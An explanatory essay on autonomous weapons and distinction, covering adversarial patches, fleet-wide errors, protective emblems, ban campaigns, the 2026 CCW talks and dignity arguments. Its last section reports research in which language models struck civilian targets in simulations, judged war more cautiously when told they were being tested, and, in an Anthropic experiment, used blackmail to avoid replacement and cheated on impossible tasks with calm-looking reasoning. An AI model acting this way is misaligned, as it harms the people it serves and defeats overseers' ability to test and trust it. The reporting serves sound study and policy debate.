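An image classifier combines evidence from thousands of pixels. In training, it learns whatever features separate the labelled pictures, including textures that a person would never notice or think relevant. Many slight changes to a picture can therefore add up to a large change in the score. If changes to 10,000 pixels each raise the score for "rifle" by 0.0002, together they raise it by two. On a scale that many classifiers use, that is enough to increase the certainty from 27% to 73%. A person may not see the changes, or may mistake them for dirt or decoration.

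Kwik's story is based on a 2017 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty, even when they turned the turtle around. A strict decision threshold gives little protection against errors made with such high certainty.

Such errors differ from ordinary recognition errors because someone has chosen what the camera will see. A test on 3,000 ordinary farmers may show a very low false-positive rate, but it won't show how the software treats farmers after an enemy has given them turtles.

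An enemy could also tamper with the training data. Kwik notes that some developers have used public datasets without checking them, and that developers sometimes leave the labelling to non-experts or outsource it. Even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data when developing drones.

A pattern that hides a vehicle from detection software in a computer test may fail outdoors, where light, angle and distance vary. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns on software that finds vehicles in aerial images. The most robust arrangement reduced the software's score for the presence of a vehicle to between about a fifth and a third of its normal level. A different arrangement had done best on the computer, so digital tests were an unreliable guide to which pattern would work once printed. Woo and Lee also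 had full knowledge of the software, which an enemy may not have.

*ARMOR* (2026) reports that a printed pattern was nearly as effective as a digital one at hiding a car from a detector. An undefended detector registered the car with a confidence of only 0.01, while one trained to resist such patterns kept a confidence of 0.75. But in tests with palm-sized model cars, the resistant detector did worse than the others on blurred images of moving cars that carried no pattern. An army might have to accept more ordinary errors in exchange for protection against deliberate deception.

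In both experiments, software failed to detect vehicles. Hiding a tank this way is normally camouflage, which is lawful. The experiments did not test whether a pattern could make a civilian look armed to a drone, so they support only part of Kwik's story.

### Errors that repeat across a fleet

Soldiers vary in what deceives them, but weapons that run the same software share its flaws. Suppose an army has 100 sentries, and an enemy's trick has a 1% chance of deceiving any given one. The trick will deceive one sentry on average if they are soldiers who judge independently, but it will deceive either all 100 or none if they are identical machines in the same conditions.

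Each trick still fools one sentry on average, but the enemy needs only one trick that works on the machines. The chance that at least one of the 100 tricks works is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, and the enemy can then use it against every machine. The Lieber Institute article on perfidy between machines adds that an army can copy a false signal to a whole fleet of vehicles, whereas human perfidy requires people who are willing to take part.

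Soldiers share training, orders and rumours, so they don't judge fully independently. But one who discovers a trick can warn the others, and they may have doubts of their own. Identical machines will go on making the same mistake until somebody notices and corrects it, which may take a long time if the army records the victims as fighters.

In Kwik's story, the deaths are obvious at once, but investigators need weeks to find the cause. The army meanwhile withdraws all its sentry guns because it can't tell which are safe. That protects the townspeople from the guns but gives the enemy a military advantage.

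Armies could limit the damage by using different software in different units, although programs trained on the same pictures may share a flaw. They could also have the guns stop automatically if they fire far more often than usual, which might have saved most of the shoppers in the story. But an enemy who learned of this rule could set off the guns, for example with decoys, and attack once the guns had shut down.

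### Is it enough to recognise what not to attack?

Some of these problems would be smaller if a weapon didn't have to identify fighters. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose "minimally-just" AI, which only checks for reasons not to strike. People choose the target, and the weapon aborts the attack if it unexpectedly detects a protective symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender. For example, a missile could turn away from a building with a red cross on its roof. Arkin's ethical governor also has to reason about proportionality and the rules of engagement, and Galliott and Scholz think this extra complexity makes fatal errors more likely.

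The proposal could prevent some terrible mistakes without software that can infer people's intentions. But most protected people display no symbol and aren't surrendering. If an officer mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the weapon will detect no red cross on him and will carry out the attack.

Fighters could also abuse the system by painting red crosses on an ammunition depot. Galliott and Scholz reply that armies could check marked sites with the Red Cross, and that copies of such a conspicuous symbol would be easy to spot from the air. This is reasonable for a building but less so for a lorry painted an hour ago, and armies can't check a white flag against any register.

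Their other answer is that the weapon aborts only when a protected sign is unexpected. If planners have established that a red cross is false, they can still attack. The same exception could let a commander bomb a real hospital by recording that he expected a red cross there, although the system would keep a log for later review.

An attacker could also alter a genuine red cross so that people still recognise it but the software does not. In 2018, Galliott and Scholz doubted that anyone could defeat a detector from every angle, at every range and in every light. The 2026 results show that printed patterns can work outdoors, but not that one pattern can defeat every detector. Galliott and Scholz proposed publishing the code and data so that researchers everywhere could find and correct weaknesses. Publication would also give enemies the same full knowledge of the software that Woo and Lee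 had.

The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart of the red cross, to mark the computer systems of medical services and relief organisations as protected from cyberattack. An ambulance could transmit a similar signal to autonomous weapons. Sparrow suggests radio beacons for hospital ships and thinks they might also help protect hospitals and churches from accidental attack.

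A cryptographic signature would make such a signal harder to forge than a painted cross, because only the holder of a secret key could produce it. But the signature would only prove who issued the emblem, so an army could still give valid emblems to its own ammunition lorries, or fighters could steal an ambulance with its transmitter running. The signal might also help an enemy find hospitals to attack. And if weapons came to depend on it, an ambulance with a broken or jammed transmitter would be in more danger than before.

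How much weight a weapon should give a protective sign depends on what share of those signs are false, which depends on how the weapon responds to them. Suppose 100 vehicles marked with red crosses approach an army's positions in a month, of which 95 are ambulances and five carry attackers. If the weapons spare them all, the five carrying attackers get through. The enemy may then send 50 falsely marked vehicles the next month. If 95 ambulances also come, only about 66% of the 145 marked vehicles will be genuine.

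If the army then stops honouring the sign, its weapons may destroy 95 ambulances along with the 50 attackers. The enemy will have no reason to keep faking the sign, so a month later, if the ambulances still have to use that road, the weapons could be destroying 95 of them and hardly any attackers.

An army can avoid both extremes by holding its fire and ordering marked vehicles to stop for inspection at a distance from its troops. Additional Protocol I already allows a force to order some medical aircraft to land for inspection. Robots could do part of this work, but the army would need enough time and distance to stop a vehicle before it reached anyone it could harm.

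## How far does the case for a ban rest on distinction?

Many organisations want a treaty that forbids weapons from selecting people as targets at all, rather than having armies tackle these problems one at a time. One of their reasons is that such weapons would attack protected people by mistake. Engineers may be able to make those mistakes rarer, but the organisations' other reasons would apply even to a weapon that never misidentified anyone.

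### What do the campaigns argue?

Distinction was central to *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report stressed the difficulty of judging intentions where fighters wear no uniform. It also argued that autonomous weapons would fail the test of proportionality and lack compassion, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for a machine's unlawful killings. So even in 2012, a machine that recognised civilians perfectly would not have satisfied the two groups.

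*A Hazard to Human Rights*, a 2025 report, relies mainly on human rights law, which also governs policing. That law allows officers to use lethal force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The report argues that a machine would have trouble interpreting the subtle behaviour that shows whether force is necessary, and could not persuade someone to give up. It also objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points, and that building and using them would require surveillance that threatens privacy. Better recognition might make the privacy problem worse. For example, to identify which mourners at a funeral had fought the week before, a drone would need records of where they had all been.

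In its June 2026 briefing on decision-support systems, Human Rights Watch makes a different argument about distinction. A person using these systems still approves each strike, but the software's statistical inferences may replace the judgement the law expects from that person. Human Rights Watch fears civilians will be less protected as states get used to this. It wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states guarantee, among other things, meaningful human control and reliable data. A more accurate system would reduce wrongful strikes but would not fully answer this complaint, because operators might trust it even more.

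The campaigns' case against autonomous weapons still rests partly on distinction. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability among the dangers. The first three largely concern whom the weapons would attack.

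Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 300 organisations, co-founded by Human Rights Watch. Anews reports that it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Neither prohibition includes an error rate. The prohibition on targeting people would cover even a sentry gun that had never mistaken a farmer for a soldier, while a ship's gun that shoots down missiles would probably face only restrictions. The coalition's policy therefore depends less than many of the arguments for it on the claim that autonomous weapons are poor at telling protected people from lawful targets.

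### Why does the ICRC want to protect soldiers from these weapons too?

Since 2021 the ICRC has similarly asked states to rule out autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict all others. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains a draft clause prohibiting weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The clause makes no exception for targeting enemy soldiers, even where no civilians are present.

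The first of the working paper's three reasons is mainly about distinction and surrender. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. That claim could become false if the machines were much better. The paper also doesn't compare this risk with the risk of sending soldiers into the same situations, so the claim doesn't show that soldiers would do better.

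Secondly, the ICRC expects that police and other security forces would start using the weapons once they existed. Recognising rioters accurately would not be enough, because a machine would also have to determine whether force was a last resort. A machine with good judgement might be able to do that.

Its third reason is that states, armed groups or criminals might acquire, modify and misuse the weapons. Machines that are better at telling people apart could increase this danger. For example, software that reliably recognised the men of one ethnic minority would help an armed group that wanted to kill them. A treaty might not stop such a group, but it could make the weapons scarcer.

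The ICRC also has a moral objection that does not depend on the weapon's accuracy. Cordula Droege, one of its directors, told the Guardian that states need not ban every autonomous weapon, but that using machines to target human beings crosses a moral line, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

The ICRC would limit the objects that autonomous weapons can target to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but is carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. Software that recognised the bus perfectly would still attack civilians. Limiting the weapon to tanks largely avoids this problem, because a tank rarely stops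 being a military objective.

### Which governments expect the weapons to help?

In a 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the United States listed five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

- Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves if they missed their targets.
- Software could make commanders more aware of civilians and civilian objects.
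- It could improve estimates of an attack's effects.
- Weapons could identify, track, select and engage targets automatically, and so strike more accurately.
- Robots could reduce the need for troops to fire immediately in self-defence.

The paper urged states to encourage such uses of the technology instead of stigmatising or banning it. But only the fourth benefit clearly requires a weapon that chooses its own targets. Software could spot civilians before a person decides whether to attack, and a remotely operated robot could approach a suspicious car. A ban limited to weapons that target people would leave most of the listed benefits lawful, including the automatic attacks on tanks that are part of the fourth.

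Russia made a broader claim at a meeting in September 2026. According to an unofficial automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegation said that it already saw great advantages in autonomous weapons for reducing harm and complying with IHL. The delegation offered no evidence for this in its statement. It also said that human control helped to ensure compliance, but that each state should decide what form the control takes.

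Neither the United States nor Israel made any claim about humanitarian benefits in its statement at that session. The United States wanted further work on how existing law applies to these weapons and suggested that states share their practices voluntarily. Israel was willing to continue the discussions and stressed that the agreed text did not settle what kind of instrument might follow. India warned against stigmatising new technology, as the United States had in 2018.

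Governments that oppose a treaty often argue that existing law is sufficient. This is a serious answer to the complaint that autonomous weapons cannot tell protected people from lawful targets. A government can say that the rule against indiscriminate attacks already covers a weapon that is very bad at telling them apart, and that a weapon that does it well does not deserve a ban.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that existing law leaves each army to assess its own weapons, usually in secret. An army may overestimate how well its drone recognises farmers, and outsiders will rarely have the data to prove it wrong. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would avoid arguments about whether a 1% error rate was acceptable in a particular village, though investigators would still need to establish that the drone had chosen its target itself. The ban would also stop some lawful attacks,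 for example on soldiers along a front line that every civilian has left. How many lawful attacks it would stop depends on whether such places stay free of civilians and whether the weapon can recognise surrender.

### What did states agree in 2026?

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

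The report adds little to the principle of distinction. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the September meeting that it affirms that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance. The ICRC said at the same meeting that the report restates general principles and rules of IHL but does not turn them into specific guidance for people who develop or use the weapons. The principle binds armies as before, and they still have no agreed way to show that a weapon is accurate enough to satisfy it.

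The July draft would have gone further. According to the ICRC's working paper, it required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and prohibited using a weapon whose effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. In September, Brazil, Norway and Ireland complained that the references to reliability and predictability had gone, and Brazil added that the prohibitions were weaker. States had removed the part of the draft that came closest to a standard for how well a weapon must recognise targets. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Norway noted that the report also recognises the need to reduce bias.

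The experts did agree on a working definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read it as covering what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between giving a weapon a specific group of targets that people have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and giving it a category, such as tanks, within which it decides what to attack. A weapon used in the second way still falls within the definition. Sari makes a similar point, that knowing which categories are lawful does not verify that the vehicle in front of the sensor belongs to one of them.

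Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Since Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it also denied that the word "must" in the text commits it to rules found only in that protocol.

The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it open negotiations on binding rules. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the parties instead agreed to spend two more years trying to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.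 The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form. It may become a binding protocol, but the mandate does not require that.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October vote in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states backed negotiations, according to Anews. About 100 countries supported binding rules at the conference itself, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

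Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, which can act without consensus. Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of making and using these weapons stayed out. A treaty without those states might still put pressure on them and keep the weapons out of many other armies, but it would do little to protect civilians in a war between two countries that rejected it.

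### What happens to the argument as machines improve?

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer warned the campaigns in 2019 not to rely too heavily on distinction. In their article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, they accept that the argument is powerful in the short run. Diplomats and lawyers are familiar with arguments about protecting civilians, which helped earlier campaigns to ban landmines and cluster munitions. But the argument from distinction depends on what machines cannot yet do. If engineers fix the problem, the argument no longer applies, and governments can even cite the improvement as a reason to use the weapons.

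In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Rosert and Sauer compare autonomous weapons with the weapons that earlier campaigns opposed. A landmine is a particular object, and an ordinary one cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, and they keep changing the software it runs on. A strategy copied from the landmine campaign therefore fits autonomous weapons badly.

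Rosert and Sauer propose putting human dignity first in the case for a ban. On this view, letting an algorithm decide to kill someone is wrong, however accurate the algorithm is, because it treats a person as an object to be processed. This argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so it fits a ban on targeting people better than the argument that autonomous weapons might mistake civilians for soldiers.

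Events have partly supported their warning, since some early claims about what machines cannot recognise were soon out of date. But distinction will remain a problem in some settings longer than in others. Software may learn to recognise a uniform on an open plain long before anyone can trust it to identify a fighter at a village funeral. Campaigners can keep using the argument for cases like the funeral, provided they don't apply it to every autonomous weapon in every war.

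Amanda Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the weaknesses of the dignity argument. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), she points out that "dignity" has several meanings and that other weapons and technologies also violate human dignity. She concludes that critics should combine several kinds of objection and not rely only on dignity.

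In the Geneva talks, neither argument has won over the governments that matter most. Ireland and Panama complained that the experts' final text had dropped its references to ethical considerations, but it had also dropped those to reliability. A campaign that had relied on only one argument would not obviously have achieved more. Still, Rosert and Sauer are right that campaigners for a lasting ban need at least one reason that a good test result could not refute.

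### Is it wrong for a machine to decide, even if it errs less?

Christof Heyns, the UN expert on extrajudicial executions whose call for a moratorium Arkin supported, gave an influential version of the dignity argument. In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns separated the question of whether a machine should ever have the power to kill from the question of how well it would comply with the law. If a machine should never have that power, its technical competence cannot justify using it.

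He later argued that a victim facing a machine loses the chance to appeal to another person. Someone facing a soldier can at least hope that the soldier will see a fellow human being and reconsider, however unlikely that is. A machine applies force because its sensor readings match a pattern that someone working for the other side programmed in advance, and no person has considered whether this individual has to die.

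One difficulty is that many victims of ordinary weapons also have no chance to appeal to their attacker. A soldier under artillery fire cannot appeal to a gunner 20 kilometres away. Heyns could answer that the gunner, or whoever gave him the coordinates, has at least decided to attack that place at that time. This answer works for a planned strike on a known position, but less well for a barrage along a whole front, where nobody knows who is in the trenches.

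It is also unclear why the dignity objection should apply only to weapons that target people directly. The ICRC would let an autonomous weapon attack a tank, although the tank's crew will probably die without anyone having considered them either. It is hard to see why it would matter to the crew that the software recognised the tank and did not reduce them to data. Treating people and tanks differently makes more sense as a way to avoid misidentification. In practice, then, the proposed ban relies on distinction to decide where the dignity argument applies.

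In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow suggests that the wrong in using autonomous weapons lies in the relationship between the attacker and the person attacked. He follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even hostile acts in war must treat the enemy as a person. A soldier who shoots an enemy has a very thin relationship with him, because he has recognised a particular person as someone he may kill. Sparrow thinks this relationship may be missing when an autonomous weapon chooses the target, because in an important sense nobody decides that this person should die. He compares the failure to other ways of showing contempt for an enemy's humanity, such as mutilating corpses.

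An obvious reply is that the officer who launched the weapon made the decision. This is convincing if she sent it against six soldiers she could see. But if she sent it to patrol a region for a month, she decided about a category of people and may never learn whom it killed. Sparrow's objection is therefore strongest against the weapons he describes as being on a long leash.

Sparrow admits that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and that people could come to regard death by machine as no worse than death by missile. He thinks the widespread revulsion at these weapons gives campaigners a chance to establish the opposite convention. Because his argument relies on convention, it is less vulnerable to improvements in technology than an argument from distinction, but more vulnerable to changes in public opinion. Opinion might well change if the weapons acquired a record of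 sparing civilians.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser consider an attacker's reasons for acting. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain race. He fights in a just war, obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Most people would still think it wrong to send him if another soldier were available, even though both would kill the same people. They argue that it is wrong because he kills for bad reasons.

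They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who does not want to hurt anybody but is unmoved by the moral reasons for and against killing. They argue that an autonomous weapon resembles him because it cannot act for moral reasons either, even if it behaves perfectly. An army therefore has some reason not to use such a weapon where a soldier could act for the right reasons.

The comparison with the racist explains why motives might matter, but an autonomous weapon has no bad motive. It is more like the sociopath, and intuitions about him are weaker. Many people would accept him as a soldier if he reliably spared civilians whom his frightened comrades would have shot. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow for this because they accept that other considerations, which could include saving lives, can outweigh their objection.

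Heller mainly replies that these arguments compare machines with a soldier who hardly exists. Critics imagine someone who sees clearly, reasons calmly and feels the weight of taking a life, whereas real soldiers are often frightened, exhausted or biased. Some critics also argue that a person who kills in war should suffer for it or risk his own life. Heller answers that many soldiers do neither, yet few people conclude that bomber crews should be forbidden to attack lawful targets.

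This reply is stronger against the claim that human killing is generally respectful than against the claim that people should at least be able to deliberate. A tired soldier who shoots without thinking has failed to deliberate when he could have, which is not true of a machine without moral understanding. His army can also train him, rest him or put him on trial. It is doubtful that this difference matters to the person who dies. It may matter more to the society that does the killing, because it affects whether anyone there must take responsibility for each death.

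### Could armies have a duty to use the better machine?

Heyns conceded that if autonomous weapons complied with the law better than soldiers, there might be a duty to use them. Arkin has argued that such a duty would be moral, and Trabucco and Heller have argued for a legal one under the rule on feasible precautions. The legal duty would cover only weapons that an army already has and can feasibly use, so it would not by itself oblige a poor country to buy autonomous weapons. It also could not oblige a state to use a weapon that the state had banned by treaty. The remaining question would be the moral one of whether the state should have agreed to a ban that would lead to more civilian deaths.

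In the earlier invented example, the soldier attacked 38 protected people, while the machine that was better at telling them from fighters attacked three for the same number of fighters. A government that refused to use the machine out of concern for its victims' dignity would be accepting wrongful attacks on 35 more people. Those people have dignity too, and most of them would presumably prefer that the government use the machine.

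A defender of dignity may answer that some acts are wrong even when they save lives. Many people think a government may not torture a prisoner's child to make the prisoner reveal where a bomb is. But torture does a terrible wrong to a child who would otherwise have gone unharmed, while most of the people the machine attacks are fighters whom soldiers would lawfully have killed anyway. The additional wrong to those fighters is only that a machine chose them. Avoiding that wrong would justify 35 deaths only if it were very serious, and neither Heyns nor Sparrow shows that it is.

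The calculation changes if the army has another way to save those lives. Suppose a remote operator with the same software would attack the same number of fighters and five protected people. Refusing to let the machine decide would then lead to two more wrongful attacks, not 35. An army that cared about both dignity and civilians would have good reason to pay for the operator and a reliable radio link, and to use the software to warn or stop the operator. The two concerns conflict seriously only where a machine acting alone does much better than any person the army could feasibly equip to make the decision. No published test has yet shown this for attacks on people.

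## What does the debate imply for general AI agents?

Most of the software in this debate does one job, such as finding people in drone video. A general AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can plan and carry out many kinds of tasks. A minority of these agents will work for armies, but nearly all will have instructions not to harm certain people. Researchers have begun to test how language models behave under the laws of war.

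### Would a language model choose civilian targets?

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. Every simulation has six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. It begins when one country launches a surprise attack on a neighbour, and it lasts 14 turns. On each turn, every country chooses up to three actions from a list of 30, which range from peace talks to air strikes.

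All three models sometimes chose to strike civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini 2.5 did so in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. That difference was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's average did not differ reliably from either.

Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices in a run. Five of the 30 possible actions are strikes on civilian targets, so a program choosing at random would pick about 42 such strikes. Even Llama 3.1 picked fewer than four, so the models mostly avoided these targets, but no deliberate strike on a hospital is acceptable.

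These strikes are evidence of wilful violations rather than misidentification, because the list names each target and describes the strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm". The models did not have to recognise anybody, so a model that passed this test perfectly could still mistake a farmer for a fighter.

The design may also have led the models to choose more violent actions. Half of the 30 available actions are strikes on military, dual-use or civilian targets, and Drinkall acknowledges that this could have encouraged aggression. On every turn, the models also received a profile of the country under attack that described its decisions as shaped by urgency and anger. The study had no human control group, so it can't show whether officers given the same list would have chosen fewer civilian strikes. Developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

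In the first four turns, the models chose a civilian strike somewhere in the simulation on 2.5% of turns, but in the last five they did so on 25.3%. By then each prompt contained a long history of attacks. A test that stopped after four turns would have missed most of the violations. This may matter for agents of any kind, since they often work on tasks that take far more than four steps.

### How do newer models do?

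*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the countries' names removed. The models had to write a plan of action for situations where the law restricts otherwise sound tactics, such as when the enemy is using human shields. The table shows six of the models. Compliance is the share of legal constraints that a model's plans respected, and recognition is the share that the model mentioned.

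| Model | Scenarios refused | Recognition | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Even the best test score is low for use in war. If a model respects each constraint 92% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 43% chance of satisfying ten constraints without a violation (0.92<sup>10</sup>).

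The last two models in the table are small enough to run on a laptop, so they are closer to what a drone could carry. Engineers often compress such models by storing each parameter in four bits. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B this way cut its compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%, and the compressed model still took about 17 seconds on average to reach a decision. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected, while the three leading commercial models usually committed subtler violations, such as misjudging whether an attack was proportionate.

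These figures warrant caution for several reasons. Three of the tested models also acted as judges, although they had to follow checklists written by military lawyers. The paper dates its tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. It gives no scores for human officers. The models read descriptions of each situation, so nobody tested whether they could find a hospital in an aerial picture.

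### Can a test certify how a model will behave?

Heller's proposal to certify weapons before use assumes that a weapon will behave in war as it did in tests. Image-recognition software can fail in war because the images differ from those used to test it. A language model may also behave differently during a test because something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war. Each prompt described the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either low or high, giving 32 combinations. Every model judged each combination ten times as it stood and ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for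 alignment with human values", for a total of 12,800 judgements.

The models' average willingness to start the war, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 20.72 without the sentence to 7.29 with it. All 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed the most, from 26.83 to 0.06.

The sentence made the models less ready to go to war, and it also changed which factors influenced their answers most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models. With it, the number of civilian victims had the largest influence on 12, mainly because success and domestic support mattered less. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of scores, the overall change in the weight on civilian victims was too small to distinguish from no change.

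Chupilkin points out that this does not show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. The extra sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so a model may have taken it as a hint about the answer the user wanted. The experiment also concerns whether to start a war, not whom to attack in one.

A model might be more cautious in certification tests than in use. In the earlier invented example, a soldier attacked 4% of protected people and a machine of equal ability, with a stricter threshold, attacked 1%. A model might behave like that machine in its tests and like the soldier in war. The certifiers would then expect it to attack 9 or 10 of the 950 protected people, but it would attack 38. Its ability to recognise people would be the same in both settings, so a test of recognition alone would not reveal the problem.

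Chupilkin recommends that testers compare how a model behaves when the test is obvious with how it behaves when the test is less obvious. Testers of a weapon could also compare the decisions it recorded in early use with its test results. They would need to keep the same version of the model throughout, because companies can change the model behind an online service without notice.

### Are language models free of fear and anger?

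Arkin expects machines to spare more civilians partly because they would have no fear or anger. That was a reasonable assumption about the software he designed, which compares a certainty score with a threshold. But language models learn from text written by people, and predicting what a frightened or angry person will write next requires some representation of fear and anger.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, 2026). They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and identified a pattern for each emotion. The patterns also responded to new situations. When a user claimed to have taken a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern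 was stronger for more dangerous doses.

The researchers next strengthened or weakened individual patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changed. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more blackmail, but a large one led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

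Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything, and notes that the released version rarely uses blackmail. But whether a machine feels anger doesn't matter to Arkin's argument. If an internal pattern resembling anger makes a machine act worse, its designers can't assume that it will stay calm. His point about self-preservation may need the same qualification, because the model used blackmail to avoid being replaced.

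Reducing fear could also make the model less safe. Weakening the "nervous" pattern led to more blackmail, perhaps because that pattern had restrained the model's behavior. Similarly, soldiers' reluctance to shoot can protect civilians they have mistaken for lawful targets.

None of these experiments involved weapons or tested whether the patterns affect how well a model recognises people. Researchers could test this by strengthening the "afraid" pattern while a model sorted pictures of armed and unarmed men. The test would resemble the police experiments with the pellet cannon and would show whether the model recognised people less well or only became readier to shoot.

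A machine has one advantage over a soldier here, which is that engineers can measure these patterns while the model works. Anthropic suggests using them as an early warning, which may be necessary because the model's own explanations can look normal. When researchers gave the model impossible programming tasks, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made it cheat more, in some cases while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical.

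### What do developers say about weapons?

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense was pressing AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), based the second refusal on performance in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and that these weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement that trained troops show every day.

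He gave no error rates for either the models or the troops. He also accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help the department make the technology more reliable. Better models could therefore resolve his objection, unlike the objection that a machine should never decide to kill. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) reports a more specific reason from a source close to the company. The source said the models behave unpredictably in new situations, which in a weapon could lead to "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation".

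A Pentagon spokesman said at the time that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, later defended giving weapons more autonomy. In WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), he imagines having 90 seconds to respond to a hypersonic missile. He says a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes", and that an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. His other example is a laser that shoots down drones approaching a base full of sleeping soldiers.

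Michael's examples are reasonable, but both involve targeting objects, and few civilians are likely to be near a missile in space. Amodei's doubts are more serious for a weapon that has to pick out fighters in a town. Both men could be right about the cases they have in mind. The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people makes nearly the same distinction between objects and people.

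The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut the company off from defence work. By September, 90% of its classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

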